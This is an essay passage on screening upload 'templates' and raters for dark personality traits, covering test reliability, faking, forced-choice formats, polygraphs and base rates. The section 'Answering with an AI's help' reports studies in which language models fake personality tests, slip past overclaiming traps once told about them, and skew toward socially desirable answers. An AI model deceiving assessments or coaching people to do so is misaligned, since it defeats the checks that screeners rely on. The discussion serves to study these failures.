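Candidates have obvious reasons to distort their answers. Even without distortion, a test can be unreliable, so the first thing to check is whether people get similar scores when they retake it. Moshagen and colleagues had 77 people take the D questionnaire twice, about 34 days apart. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.95 for the 70-item version and 0.90 for the 16-item version, which is very good, although 77 is a small group.

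Scales for separate traits are often shorter and less precise. Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026), in *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, gave 395 workers in Spain a common 28-item questionnaire with seven statements for each of the four traits. Its reliability, judged by how consistently people answered statements about the same trait, was between 0.72 and 0.78. The typical error in one person's score follows from a standard formula:

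error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of 0.75, the standard error of a score is half a standard deviation, so the 95% margin is about one standard deviation in each direction. A candidate who seems clearly more callous than average might be average. With a reliability of 0.90, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Errors of this size average out when researchers compare hundreds of people, but not when a laboratory is considering one template.

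A repeatable score may still be wrong, so it helps to ask someone else about the candidate. *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports* (Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies in which about 7,000 people rated themselves and somebody else rated them too. The average correlation between the two ratings was 0.47 for psychopathy, 0.44 for narcissism and 0.41 for Machiavellianism. Only one of the studies covered sadism, and it found a correlation of 0.36 between students' ratings of themselves and their classmates' ratings of them.

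This is respectable agreement by the standards of personality research, but it is less impressive for picking out extreme cases. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.47, only about 22% of the people who rate themselves in the top 5% for psychopathy would also be rated in the top 5% by their acquaintances. Results also varied widely between studies, so the correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.75.

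Self-ratings and observer ratings of psychopathy and Machiavellianism agreed better when the observer knew the person well. In one study, the correlation for psychopathy was 0.09 when the observers were strangers on Facebook and 0.64 among Croatian couples. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports that people tend to assume that someone they know well is about as moral as they are, but still judge that person's honesty and proneness to guilt reasonably accurately. A laboratory would probably learn more from a candidate's former partner or flatmate than from everything the candidate had posted online. The two ratings could still agree and both be wrong if the candidate has deceived her partner as well as herself.

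Behaviour is a better check than a second opinion. Moshagen and colleagues asked people to toss a coin twice and report the result. Those who reported two heads could skip a tedious task, and nobody could tell whether they had lied. After the team allowed for people who really had tossed two heads, cheating correlated with D at 0.34. In other tasks, people divided real money between themselves and a stranger. D correlated with selfish choices at 0.43, and with giving up money to make the stranger lose even more at 0.22.

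So D helps predict what people do when no one can catch them, which is what a screener wants to know. But it doesn't predict much about any one person. Suppose half of a large group cheated. With a correlation of 0.34, roughly 61% of those with above-average D scores would have cheated, compared with 39% of those below average. The reward for cheating was also small, since it only spared people a few minutes of boredom.

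### When the expert has a client

The Checklist avoids some weaknesses of questionnaires because a trained assessor makes the ratings and can check the person's story against the files. But the assessor can also be biased. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) discusses earlier research on American court cases about whether to keep sex offenders confined after their sentences. That research found that experts for the state reported much higher Checklist scores than experts for the defence.

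One possible explanation is that lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether being hired by one side itself shifts experts' scores. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from their files on two instruments, including the Checklist. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 of a standard deviation, which means the average expert on the prosecution side would score an offender higher than about 80% of those on the defence side.

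These experts had no relationship with the offenders and only a brief one with their supposed employer. A laboratory's own psychologist would be under more pressure, especially if colleagues had spent a year preparing to scan a particular volunteer. The obvious remedy is for someone outside the laboratory to hire the assessors, without telling them which volunteer the laboratory prefers.

### Misconduct at work

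The largest body of evidence about what these tests predict comes from research on workplaces. These studies usually measure counterproductive work behaviour, which includes stealing supplies, arriving late, bullying colleagues and doing sloppy work on purpose. Navas and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) that found positive but weak correlations between this behaviour and each of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. In their own sample of 395 workers, the correlations with misconduct against the employer were 0.37 for sadism, 0.36 for psychopathy, 0.28 for Machiavellianism and 0.11 for narcissism.

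Integrity tests are aimed more directly at misconduct. Some use explicit questions about theft and applicants' attitudes to it, while others use broader personality questions to assess honesty. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies and found an average correlation of 0.32 with misconduct, after correcting for errors in how the studies measured misconduct. The corrected correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when the data came from employers' records and 0.11 when other people reported it.

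Part of the gap must come from misconduct that nobody noticed. But people willing to admit to bad attitudes are also more willing to admit to bad behaviour, which raises the correlation without making the test better at finding people who hide both. The same doubt applies to the figures from Spain, because those workers also reported their own misconduct.

Navas and colleagues wanted a test that candidates would find harder to see through, so they added one to an existing computer game. The player has just started work at a space base whose security is under threat, and at certain points chooses between three responses that represent low, medium and high levels of dark personality. The team wrote 15 scenarios and, after consulting experts, tried 12 of them on workers. Five were good enough to keep. The game takes about 15 minutes, including a conventional personality questionnaire.

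Scores on the five scenarios correlated at 0.40 with sadism on the ordinary questionnaire, 0.35 with Machiavellianism, 0.23 with narcissism and 0.19 with psychopathy. The low correlation with psychopathy is a serious weakness for a screener looking mainly for callousness. The game correlated at about 0.2 with the two kinds of misconduct, less than the sadism and psychopathy questionnaires did. Once the team controlled for the Big Five, the standard broad dimensions of personality, the scenarios did not improve the prediction of misconduct.

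Even these results probably overstate how well the game works, because the team used the same 395 people to choose the five scenarios and to evaluate them. The team also didn't test whether players can fake their scores. People who played the game before filling in the questionnaires got slightly darker scores than those who played it afterwards. The team suggests this could mean the game is hard to fake, but it might just mean that the questionnaires had made the second group more guarded. The idea is interesting, but for now the game performs worse than the questionnaires it might replace.

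### From stolen stationery to catastrophe

A laboratory mainly wants to know whether a template, or her copies, would one day betray everybody who depended on them. A test that predicts petty misconduct, such as taking home office supplies, may be a poor guide to that, because the two can have different causes. In the Spanish sample, conscientiousness predicted misconduct against the employer better than any other trait, including the dark traits, with a correlation of −0.49. Disorganised people come in late and cut corners, but a patient, orderly person with no concern for others might have an excellent work record until they stood to gain from doing something terrible.

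Zhao, Zhang and Xu (2016), in *Does the Dark Triad of Personality Predict Corrupt Intention?*, studied bribery, which is closer to betrayal. They asked Chinese adults to imagine situations in which they could offer or take a bribe. Psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism all predicted greater willingness to do both. For psychopathy and narcissism, part of the link with taking bribes came from a belief that luck would protect the taker from punishment. This explanation didn't hold for Machiavellianism, which is consistent with that trait's association with calculation. But people risk nothing by accepting an imaginary bribe in an anonymous survey, while real officials could lose their careers and often face temptation for years.

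Callousness still plausibly makes catastrophic betrayal more likely, and the coin-toss result supports the idea that dark traits matter more when nobody is watching. That would justify treating a high score as a warning, but not clearing someone because of a low score, since no one has measured how often low scorers commit catastrophic betrayals.

Measuring catastrophic betrayal directly would be close to impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 10,000 would commit one if given the chance. A study of 395 workers would have about a 4% chance of including even one such person. To find 30, researchers would have to test about 300,000 people, give them all the opportunity, and wait to see who took it.

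## Can candidates fake the tests?

Someone who hopes to become a template has a great deal to gain by lying, unlike the people in most of the studies so far. Lying is also easy on questionnaires about dark traits, because anyone who reads "I tend not to worry about the morality of my actions" can guess which answer a laboratory would prefer.

Psychologists call it faking when someone deliberately answers a test to look better than she is. To do it well, she has to recognise what a statement measures, work out what kind of person the tester wants, and choose the answer that person would give. *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions* (Bill, Melchers and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which faking requires capacity, willingness and opportunity. Capacity includes intelligence, social skill and knowledge of what the test measures. Willingness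 depends on her character and her chance of getting caught, and opportunity depends on the test itself.

Self-deception can produce the same answers without any lying. A narcissist who sincerely thinks he is generous will describe himself as generous whether or not a job depends on it. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* follows the psychologist Delroy Paulhus in reserving "faking" for the deliberate kind. Most countermeasures are aimed at liars and would miss this man, though someone who has lived with him might notice his narcissism.

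### The same people, tested twice

The cleanest way to measure faking is to test people once when the result matters and once when it doesn't. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, did this with 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria. The applicants first took a voluntary survey that didn't affect their admission, then later answered the same questions as part of the entrance exam. Scores ran from 1 to 5.

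| Trait | Average in the survey | Average in the exam | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 3.48 | 3.97 | 0.92 |
| Openness | 4.23 | 4.37 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.30 | 4.44 | 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 4.06 | 4.20 | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | 4.07 | 4.18 | 0.19 |

The effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. Agreeableness, the trait in the table most nearly opposed to callousness, rose least. That is only mildly reassuring, because these would-be teachers already rated themselves above 4 out of 5 when nothing was at stake, so their scores had limited room to rise. They also took that survey while registering for the exam, so some may already have been inflating their answers.

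Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, combined 20 studies that had tested real applicants twice, once while applying and once in a low-stakes setting. People's scores were moderately more desirable when they were applying. The shift was larger, and people's ranking less stable, in studies where they took the test as applicants first. Weissenbacher and colleagues ran the low-stakes test first, so their figures may be too low.

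Faking changes how candidates rank because some exaggerate more than others. *Do applicants fake?* describes a study that asked people who had applied for a job to retake the personality test honestly. Between 30 and 50% had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a difference counted as faking, and the ranking changed enough to affect who would have been hired. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* reports earlier estimates of 14 to 40%, with a consensus of about 25%. A five-point scale makes the problem worse because candidates who honestly score near the top have little room to rise, so fakers can catch up with them.

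Personality tests still predict outcomes when people fake their answers, but less well. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated groups in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*. The motivated groups were either real applicants or people told to fake, and their scores' correlation with outcomes such as managers' ratings was 64 to 72% as strong as the honest groups'. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found a larger drop in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, where the correlation in matched studies was 0.27 at low stakes and 0.12 at high stakes.

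These averages probably overstate how well the tests would work for choosing a template. An applicant who can tell what an employer wants, and supply it, may well be good at the job. Weissenbacher and colleagues mention a view that adapting one's answers to the situation is rather positive. But a laboratory worried about manipulation should be more concerned, because skill at giving convincing false answers is part of what it wants to keep out.

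### Who fakes?

Bill and colleagues asked people to imagine a selection interview and say how far they would flatter the interviewer, invent experience or hide their failings. They ran three studies, with 96 psychology students, 114 people recruited for having a job, and 711 students and non-students. In all three, people with high Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, were less inclined to fake, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.47. In the largest study, the intention to fake also correlated with Machiavellianism (0.42), narcissism (0.29) and psychopathy (0.21).

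So the people a screener most wants to catch are, on average, more willing to deceive her. But the figures are rough. The psychopathy scale had only three statements and a reliability of 0.55. Bill and colleagues also point out that some Honesty-Humility statements, such as one about not using flattery to get a raise, are nearly questions about faking. A skilled liar could also deny that she would lie.

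In the largest study, 601 of the 711 people leaned towards honesty. About 36% of the reasons they gave were that lies come out or have bad consequences, and 13% were moral. Among those who said when they expected trouble, more expected it later, on the job, than during or just after the interview. That may be why warning people that the employer would contact their references had so little effect, slightly reducing the intention to fake in one of three studies. Fear of being found out later would restrain a template less, since her copies might have no manager.

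The Austrian study measured changes in scores, which are better evidence than intentions. Conscientious applicants raised their emotional stability scores more than others did, and emotionally stable applicants raised their conscientiousness and agreeableness scores more, although Weissenbacher and colleagues had expected both groups to fake less. More intelligent applicants also raised two of the five scores further, which fits the idea that faking takes ability. But all the team's measures together explained at most 7% of the variation in faking on any trait, so a screener couldn't work out who had faked from the rest of their profile. The link with intelligence is still a concern, since a laboratory would presumably want an unusually intelligent template.

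### Lie scales

The oldest defence is to hide a lie scale, also called an impression management scale, in the questionnaire. It asks about virtues that hardly anyone has, such as never having stolen anything. Someone who claims too many of them is presumably lying in other answers too.

*Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper by the test publisher Hogrefe, acknowledges the weaknesses of lie scales. Scores on them correlate with real emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness, so the scales can also flag people who are as good as they say. This is a serious fault for a laboratory that wants an exceptionally scrupulous template, because it could lead the laboratory to reject the people it is looking for. When researchers used lie scores to correct the other scores, the corrected scores usually predicted job performance no better, and sometimes worse.

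Overclaiming tests are subtler. Candidates rate how familiar they are with a list of people, places and things, some of which don't exist, and are scored on how often they claim to recognise the invented ones. But cleverer people tend to get higher overclaiming scores, so a cut-off could exclude able candidates who haven't faked anything. Both methods also depend on candidates not knowing how the tests detect faking, which anyone can read about in an afternoon.

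### Forced choice

A forced-choice test prevents candidates from agreeing with every flattering statement. They see two or more statements that look equally attractive and choose the one most like them, and sometimes also the one least like them. If no answer makes a better impression than the others, telling the truth is easiest.

Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, combined 82 samples totaling 106,266 people and grouped the tests by how they are scored. In an "ipsative" test, every candidate's scores add up to the same total, so a high score on one trait forces the others down. The scores can show that a candidate is more careful than kind, but not whether she is kinder than the next candidate, which is what a screener needs to know. "Quasi-ipsative" tests relax this constraint enough to allow comparisons between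 people. Martínez and Salgado conclude that quasi-ipsative tests are also harder to fake, though the experimental evidence is mixed. In studies that tested the same people answering honestly and faking, faking raised conscientiousness scores by 0.41 of a standard deviation on quasi-ipsative tests and by 1.08 on ipsative ones, although the ipsative figure comes from only 366 people. In studies that compared separate honest and faking groups, the ipsative tests did better, with a difference of 0.18 compared with 0.53 for quasi-ipsative tests.

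Results from real applicants matter more than those from volunteers pretending to be applicants. The next table shows how many standard deviations higher applicants scored than non-applicants.

| Trait | Ordinary questionnaires | Quasi-ipsative forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | −0.09 |
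| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Martínez and Salgado conclude that forced-choice tests resist faking, and their table supports this for four of the traits. The format made almost no difference for conscientiousness, probably because every applicant knows employers want conscientious staff. Even when two statements are equally attractive in general, an applicant who knows what the tester wants can tell which one to choose.

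That is a problem for tests of dark traits, which the meta-analysis didn't cover. To disguise a statement about cruelty, the test designer would have to pair it with an equally unattractive one, perhaps about laziness. But a candidate who knows the laboratory is screening for cruelty will choose the statement about laziness.

The evidence also has a flaw. Martínez and Salgado found that an earlier meta-analysis relied heavily on a study of more than 120,000 people in which the supposedly honest group probably believed that their answers counted too. If both groups fake, their scores differ little even if the test is easy to fool.

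### Acquaintances and interviewers

A candidate can't fill in her former partner's questionnaire, but Althaus and Baumann warn that a malevolent person may have charmed her friends and colleagues, and could bribe or manipulate them. People may also be afraid to criticise someone powerful, even anonymously, if she could guess who had said what. Acquaintance ratings are therefore likely to work best on candidates who don't yet have much power. The laboratory should choose whom to ask, and include people the candidate has fallen out with, because she can't easily charm all of them again.

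Interviews are a weaker check than most interviewers believe. *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) concludes that most applicants fake at least somewhat, and Bill and colleagues cite research showing that interviewers can hardly detect it. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed guide. This makes candidates easier to compare and gives charming ones less chance to steer the conversation, but candidates can still rehearse a false story. Asking follow-up questions may not help, because earlier research that Bill and colleagues review linked it to more faking.

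Asking about things that somebody can check probably helps more. Hogrefe contrasts the statement "I take on extra work" with a question about how many hours of overtime you worked last month. A laboratory could ask a candidate to describe a time when she had power over someone who had wronged her, then find out who else was there and call them.

### Tests of behaviour

Some police forces secretly test their officers' honesty by staging opportunities for corruption and watching what the officers do. An officer can pass only by behaving well, and if she doesn't know which situations are staged, she has to behave well in all of them.

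Staging convincing situations is expensive, and candidates to be scanned as a template would know they were being watched. A patient candidate could treat every lost wallet as a test and behave well until the scan was over. The laboratory would learn that she can behave well for a year, which is useful to know, but so could someone with the calculated kind of malevolence that worries Althaus and Baumann most.

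Psychologists have also designed performance tests that conceal which trait they measure. Althaus and Baumann report, from what they call a cursory reading of the literature, that the few existing tests of this kind seem to have low validity. The computer game that Navas and colleagues tried on Spanish workers likewise predicted misconduct less well than ordinary questionnaires did. Measures that are harder to game tend to be noisier, so a screener may have to accept less accuracy to make faking harder.

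### Brain measures

Althaus and Baumann suggest that measures of the brain or body might be particularly hard to manipulate. A scanner might detect pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone watches a person or an animal in pain. The main techniques are functional MRI, which infers brain activity from blood flow, and EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp and can detect a response within milliseconds.

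Measuring pupils may be a cheaper test that is hard to fake. Pupils normally widen when someone sees a disturbing picture, and the muscles responsible are smooth muscle, which people can't move at will. In a small British study of men in secure hospitals, the pupils of 25 men with high scores on the interpersonal and emotional features of psychopathy widened less in the first two seconds after an unpleasant picture than those of 27 men with low scores. People can widen their pupils indirectly, for example by doing mental arithmetic, but producing the right response to the right picture that quickly would be difficult.

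None of this is close to a usable test. The studies are mostly small, the differences they find are often small too, and an average difference between two groups is weak evidence about one candidate. Researchers also need known cases to calibrate a brain test, and Althaus and Baumann point out that diagnosed psychopaths, the obvious source, are unrepresentative of the dangerous people who never get a diagnosis. They also object on ethical grounds that a scan judges people by their brains rather than their actions. A weak response to a picture of suffering doesn't establish a wish to cause it. Surgeons, for example, presumably learn to control their responses.

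Such tests would usually be too expensive and intrusive to use on contract raters. Expense and intrusion are smaller obstacles with an upload candidate, because the laboratory would be recording the candidate's brain in great detail anyway.

### Answering with an AI's help

Faking a test used to require some insight into what the tester wanted, but a candidate can now paste the job description and the questions into a chatbot. Hogrefe cites surveys in which 29% to 38% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI to complete recruitment tests.

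In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper two personality tests, one fairly easy for people to fake and one harder. According to Hogrefe's summary of this and a companion study, the models generally produced more desirable profiles than students who had been told to fake. The models did less well on integrity, and forced-choice tests that used whole phrases were harder to fake for both models and students.

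A later experiment by Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, found that ChatGPT didn't consistently beat human fakers. But when the team told it that the test contained traps for fakers, it claimed to recognise fewer invented items, and its overclaiming score was no longer meaningfully different from the human fakers'. The models in the earlier studies are several generations old, so it isn't safe to assume that integrity will remain a weak spot.

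A chatbot may supply flattering answers even if the candidate doesn't ask for them. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* describes research in which language models identified a personality test from a handful of questions and shifted towards socially desirable answers. Larger and newer models generally shifted more.

Test publishers can look for traces of this kind of help, such as long pauses or switching between browser tabs, but Hogrefe concedes that these signs prove nothing about an individual. A laboratory with five candidates for a template can seat them in a supervised room without devices. Supervision is less practical for several thousand raters working from home, and it doesn't stop anyone from rehearsing with a chatbot for months beforehand. An AI that plays a sceptical interviewer and criticises each answer could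 give an ordinary liar coaching that once required an expert.

Screeners can also use AI. Language models can estimate some personality traits from text messages and other digital traces, and messages that a candidate sent to friends ten years ago are hard to fake now. But reading them is a serious invasion of privacy, and the candidate could delete the worst ones before handing over the rest. It is also much easier to tell from someone's messages that she is outgoing than to detect callousness that she hid from her friends. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, regard generative AI as both a possible remedy and a tool for faking, and call for more research on it.

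### Is a test that people can fool better than none?

Althaus and Baumann hope for tests that are "manipulation-proof", meaning hard to game. They argue that the most dangerous people know how important it is to hide what they are, and have the intelligence and self-control to do it. Such people might even pretend to have the opposite personality, as many dictators did when they posed as selfless servants of the people.

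Many people suspected what Hitler, Stalin and Mao were like, but saying so was dangerous, and without objective evidence others could dismiss the accusation as slander. Althaus and Baumann argue that a test everybody trusted could have turned these private suspicions into common knowledge. They suggest that nobody has built one because the research is difficult and expensive, some organisations benefit from ruthless people, and most of us overrate our ability to spot them. They think such a test would be valuable even if only a few companies or government departments adopted it.

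People who share this concern disagree about what to do in the meantime. Optimists say that noisy screening is probably better than none, since the alternative is usually the informal, disorganised judgment of whoever is hiring. They would start with tests that only inform a decision, and they expect early users to create demand for better ones. Pessimists reply that psychologists have worked on faking for decades, that forced-choice tests date back to the 1940s, and that the easy improvements have probably been made. Others think questionnaires do more harm than good in screening, though they are still valuable in anonymous research, and that the effort should go into combining several objective measures whose errors are unrelated.

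Personality tests keep a good part of their power to predict how people do at work even when candidates fake them, so "worse than useless" is too strong as a general claim. Even if the only people who fail a test are those who admit to being callous, rejecting them removes some callous people from the pool. But the claim could easily be true of a laboratory that used the results badly. If it chose the candidates with the best scores, it would favour the best liars along with the best people. If it skipped the phone calls to former colleagues because a candidate scored well, it would lose better evidence than the test provides.

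## What does an imperfect test achieve when dangerous people are rare?

If a trait is rare, most of the people flagged by a fairly accurate test won't have it. The test wrongly flags only a small share of harmless people, but there are thousands of them and only a few dangerous people, so the false flags outnumber the correct ones.

### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. The simplest version uses odds, which here compare the number of dangerous people in a group with the number of harmless ones:

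odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is the share of dangerous people who get that result divided by the share of harmless people who do. For a flag it is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and for a pass it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to become a template, 4.5% of them are dangerous, and the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. The 4.5% is the disputed estimate of psychopathy among adults, and a pool of volunteers could contain a higher share. Before the test, an applicant's odds of being dangerous are 450 to 9,550, or about 1 to 21. A flag multiplies those odds by 4 (0.8/0.2), and a pass divides them by 4.

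| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 450 | 9,550 | 4.5% |
| Flagged | 360 | 1,910 | 15.9% |
| Passed | 90 | 7,640 | 1.2% |

The odds are more than five to one that a flagged candidate is harmless, so the result would be a very poor basis for accusing her of anything. To be 90% sure that a flagged candidate was dangerous, a screener would need a test with a likelihood ratio of about 190, meaning that a dangerous person was about 190 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. If that test still caught 80% of dangerous people, it could mistakenly flag only 0.4% of harmless ones, instead of 20%.

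The same test is much more useful to a laboratory that needs only a few people and doesn't mind whom it turns away. If the laboratory picked five templates at random from all the candidates, it would have a 21% chance of including at least one dangerous person, compared with about 6% if it picked them from those who passed. The test would exclude a fifth of the harmless candidates, but 7,640 would remain.

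Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test should produce more correct decisions than someone could make from the base rate alone. The test in the illustration fails badly by this standard, because it classifies 8,000 people correctly, while a screener who assumed everyone was harmless would classify 9,550 correctly.

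Counting correct decisions makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Rejecting everyone the test flags turns away 5.3 harmless people for each dangerous one, so it is worthwhile if accepting a dangerous person is more than 5.3 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one. That is surely true of a template whose copies might run part of an economy. It is doubtful for a rater, because her colleagues would usually outvote a callous choice and the company would lose many good raters.

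### How generous is 80%?

Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous person gets a worse score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each correspond to an AUC of about 0.88.

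Tests that try to predict who will commit violence do worse than that. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. For the four tools with enough good data to combine, average AUCs for predicting violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias.

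A test with an AUC of 0.70 could have a sensitivity and specificity of about 64% each. In the illustration, 2.5% of those who passed would be dangerous, so the test would remove less than half of the original risk. Predicting a crime years ahead is harder than detecting a trait someone already has, but a laboratory ultimately cares about what its template will do.

*A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* (Singh, Grann and colleagues, 2012) reports a Swedish study of a screening tool meant to spare low-risk patients a long assessment. The tool gave one point each for being male, being young (the best cutoff was 32), having a criminal conviction, abusing alcohol and abusing other drugs. Anyone with two or more points would get the long assessment. Singh and colleagues chose this low threshold because they thought missing a violent patient was worse than assessing a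 harmless one.

Of the 5,666 patients who could be followed for five years, 4.0% were convicted of a violent crime, close to the base rate in the illustration. The tool flagged about two-thirds of the patients as above the threshold, and 5.5% of them were convicted, compared with 1.1% of those below it. So the tool was fairly good at finding people who were unlikely to be violent, but nearly 95% of those it flagged had no violent conviction within five years. A laboratory couldn't just use the same five questions, because a callous professional with a clean record might well score zero.

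### The polygraph

Security agencies have a harder version of this problem, because spies are much rarer than psychopaths. One of their tools is the polygraph, which records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner looks for reactions that might indicate lying, but a truthful person may also react because she is afraid of not being believed.

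The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), still the best-known review of the evidence, gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a test with an AUC of 0.90. That is better than the Council expected from real polygraphs. The agency can set the test's threshold to catch more spies or to flag fewer innocent employees.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
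|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Friendly | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the suspicious threshold, the agency would have to investigate about 200 loyal employees for each spy it caught. With the friendly threshold, the test would be right about more than 99.5% of employees but would miss most of the spies. Declaring everyone loyal, which would catch no spies, would be right about 99.9% of employees.

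The National Research Council found that the share of people failing a polygraph who are guilty depends far more on the base rate than on the test's threshold or accuracy. Suppose a less accurate polygraph, with an AUC of 0.80, is set to catch half of the liars. If police use it on suspects who already have a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who fail will be guilty. If an agency uses the same test at the same setting on staff of whom one in 1,000 is a spy, about 0.4% of those who fail will be spies.

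The evidence that the polygraph works comes mostly from mock crimes. The Council estimated its accuracy from 57 studies, all of which involved lies about a specific incident. It concluded that the test can separate liars from truthful people in such cases "well above chance, though well below perfection", provided the people tested haven't learned to beat it. Screening is harder because the questions are vaguer. An employee asked whether she has ever revealed classified information may not know whether a careless remark to her husband counts. The Council found only one field study directly relevant to screening applicants, and it was flawed.

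People can also learn to beat the test, since mental or physical effort can alter every response that a polygraph measures. Under some laboratory conditions, liars have used such countermeasures to appear truthful. The Council didn't know whether they could also fool an examiner trained to look for countermeasures. It worried most about people who pose serious security threats, because they have the strongest motive to learn these techniques and the resources to do so.

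In practice, agencies seemed to favour friendly thresholds. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence tests in which 290 people, about 3%, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. At that rate most spies would presumably pass, as some real ones have. Yet the Council found that security officials widely believed passing the test cleared a person of suspicion. In the Council's example, passing at the friendly threshold lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.10% to 0.08%.

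A polygraph can be useful without being accurate if people believe in it. Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has given about 1,200 tests, said in Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) that he had heard more confessions before attaching the sensors than after. The Council accepts that polygraphs probably deter some wrongdoing and prompt some admissions. But a template candidate clever enough to concern a laboratory could read the research and keep quiet. US federal law also bars most private employers from giving the test to employees, so an American AI company might not be able to use it.

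*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) reviewed the studies published since the Council's report and found that their quality had changed little and that the report's main conclusions still stood. Defenders of the technique claim it is at least 90% accurate. The dispute over accuracy matters less for screening, because even a polygraph that correctly classified 90% of spies and 90% of loyal staff would catch nine of the ten spies and also flag 999 loyal employees.

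The same arithmetic limits newer methods. According to declassified slides and earlier statements described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026), the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Its vetting agency now says its work on modernising the polygraph doesn't involve generative AI or analysis of faces or voices. The agency didn't mention the slides' other models, which were meant to spot deceptive patterns of speech. Critics warn that such tools would add errors of their own.

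### A second look at those who pass

The Council recommends that agencies treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, much as doctors follow a worrying mammogram with a biopsy. But agencies had no follow-up test known to be more accurate than the polygraph, and fully investigating every loyal employee who failed would be expensive.

A laboratory choosing templates should instead investigate the candidates who pass, because one of them will get the role. It also has few enough finalists to do this properly. In the illustration, a second test as good as the first would cut the share of dangerous people among those who pass from 1.2% to 0.3%, if the two tests made their mistakes independently. If the second test was another questionnaire, a good liar would probably pass both, and the share might stay close to 1.2%. Calls to a candidate's former colleagues are a better second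 test, even if they are no more accurate on average, because the candidate's skill at answering questionnaires doesn't affect what the colleagues remember.

### Picking the best of a thousand

A laboratory might rank all the candidates and take the one with the best score, instead of rejecting the worst. This works surprisingly well if nobody cheats on the test. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and both their scores and their true levels of the dangerous trait follow bell curves. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.3, even for extreme scores, which is close to the correlations between existing tests and cheating or misconduct at work.

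The best of 1,000 scores is typically about 3.24 standard deviations better than average. Since the correlation is 0.3, the winner's true trait will on average be 0.3 × 3.24, or 0.97 standard deviations better than average. Her true trait could vary around that estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95. The worst 4.5% of people are at least 1.70 standard deviations worse than average, so the winner would have to be at least 2.67 standard deviations worse than expected to be among them. The chance of that is about 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for someone picked at random.

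This risk is lower than the 1.2% from the 80% test, even though a test with a correlation of 0.3 is much weaker. The difference comes from choosing only the top scorer out of a thousand people. The calculation assumes that the test can distinguish the best candidate from other excellent ones, but on many questionnaires dozens of people would tie near the top. If 50 tied and the laboratory chose one of them at random, the risk would be about 0.8%.

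Faking could ruin this result, depending on who fakes. If it simply lowered the correlation from 0.3 to about 0.2, roughly the average loss Speer and colleagues found, the winner's chance of being dangerous would rise to only 0.9%. Ranking would still be well worth doing.

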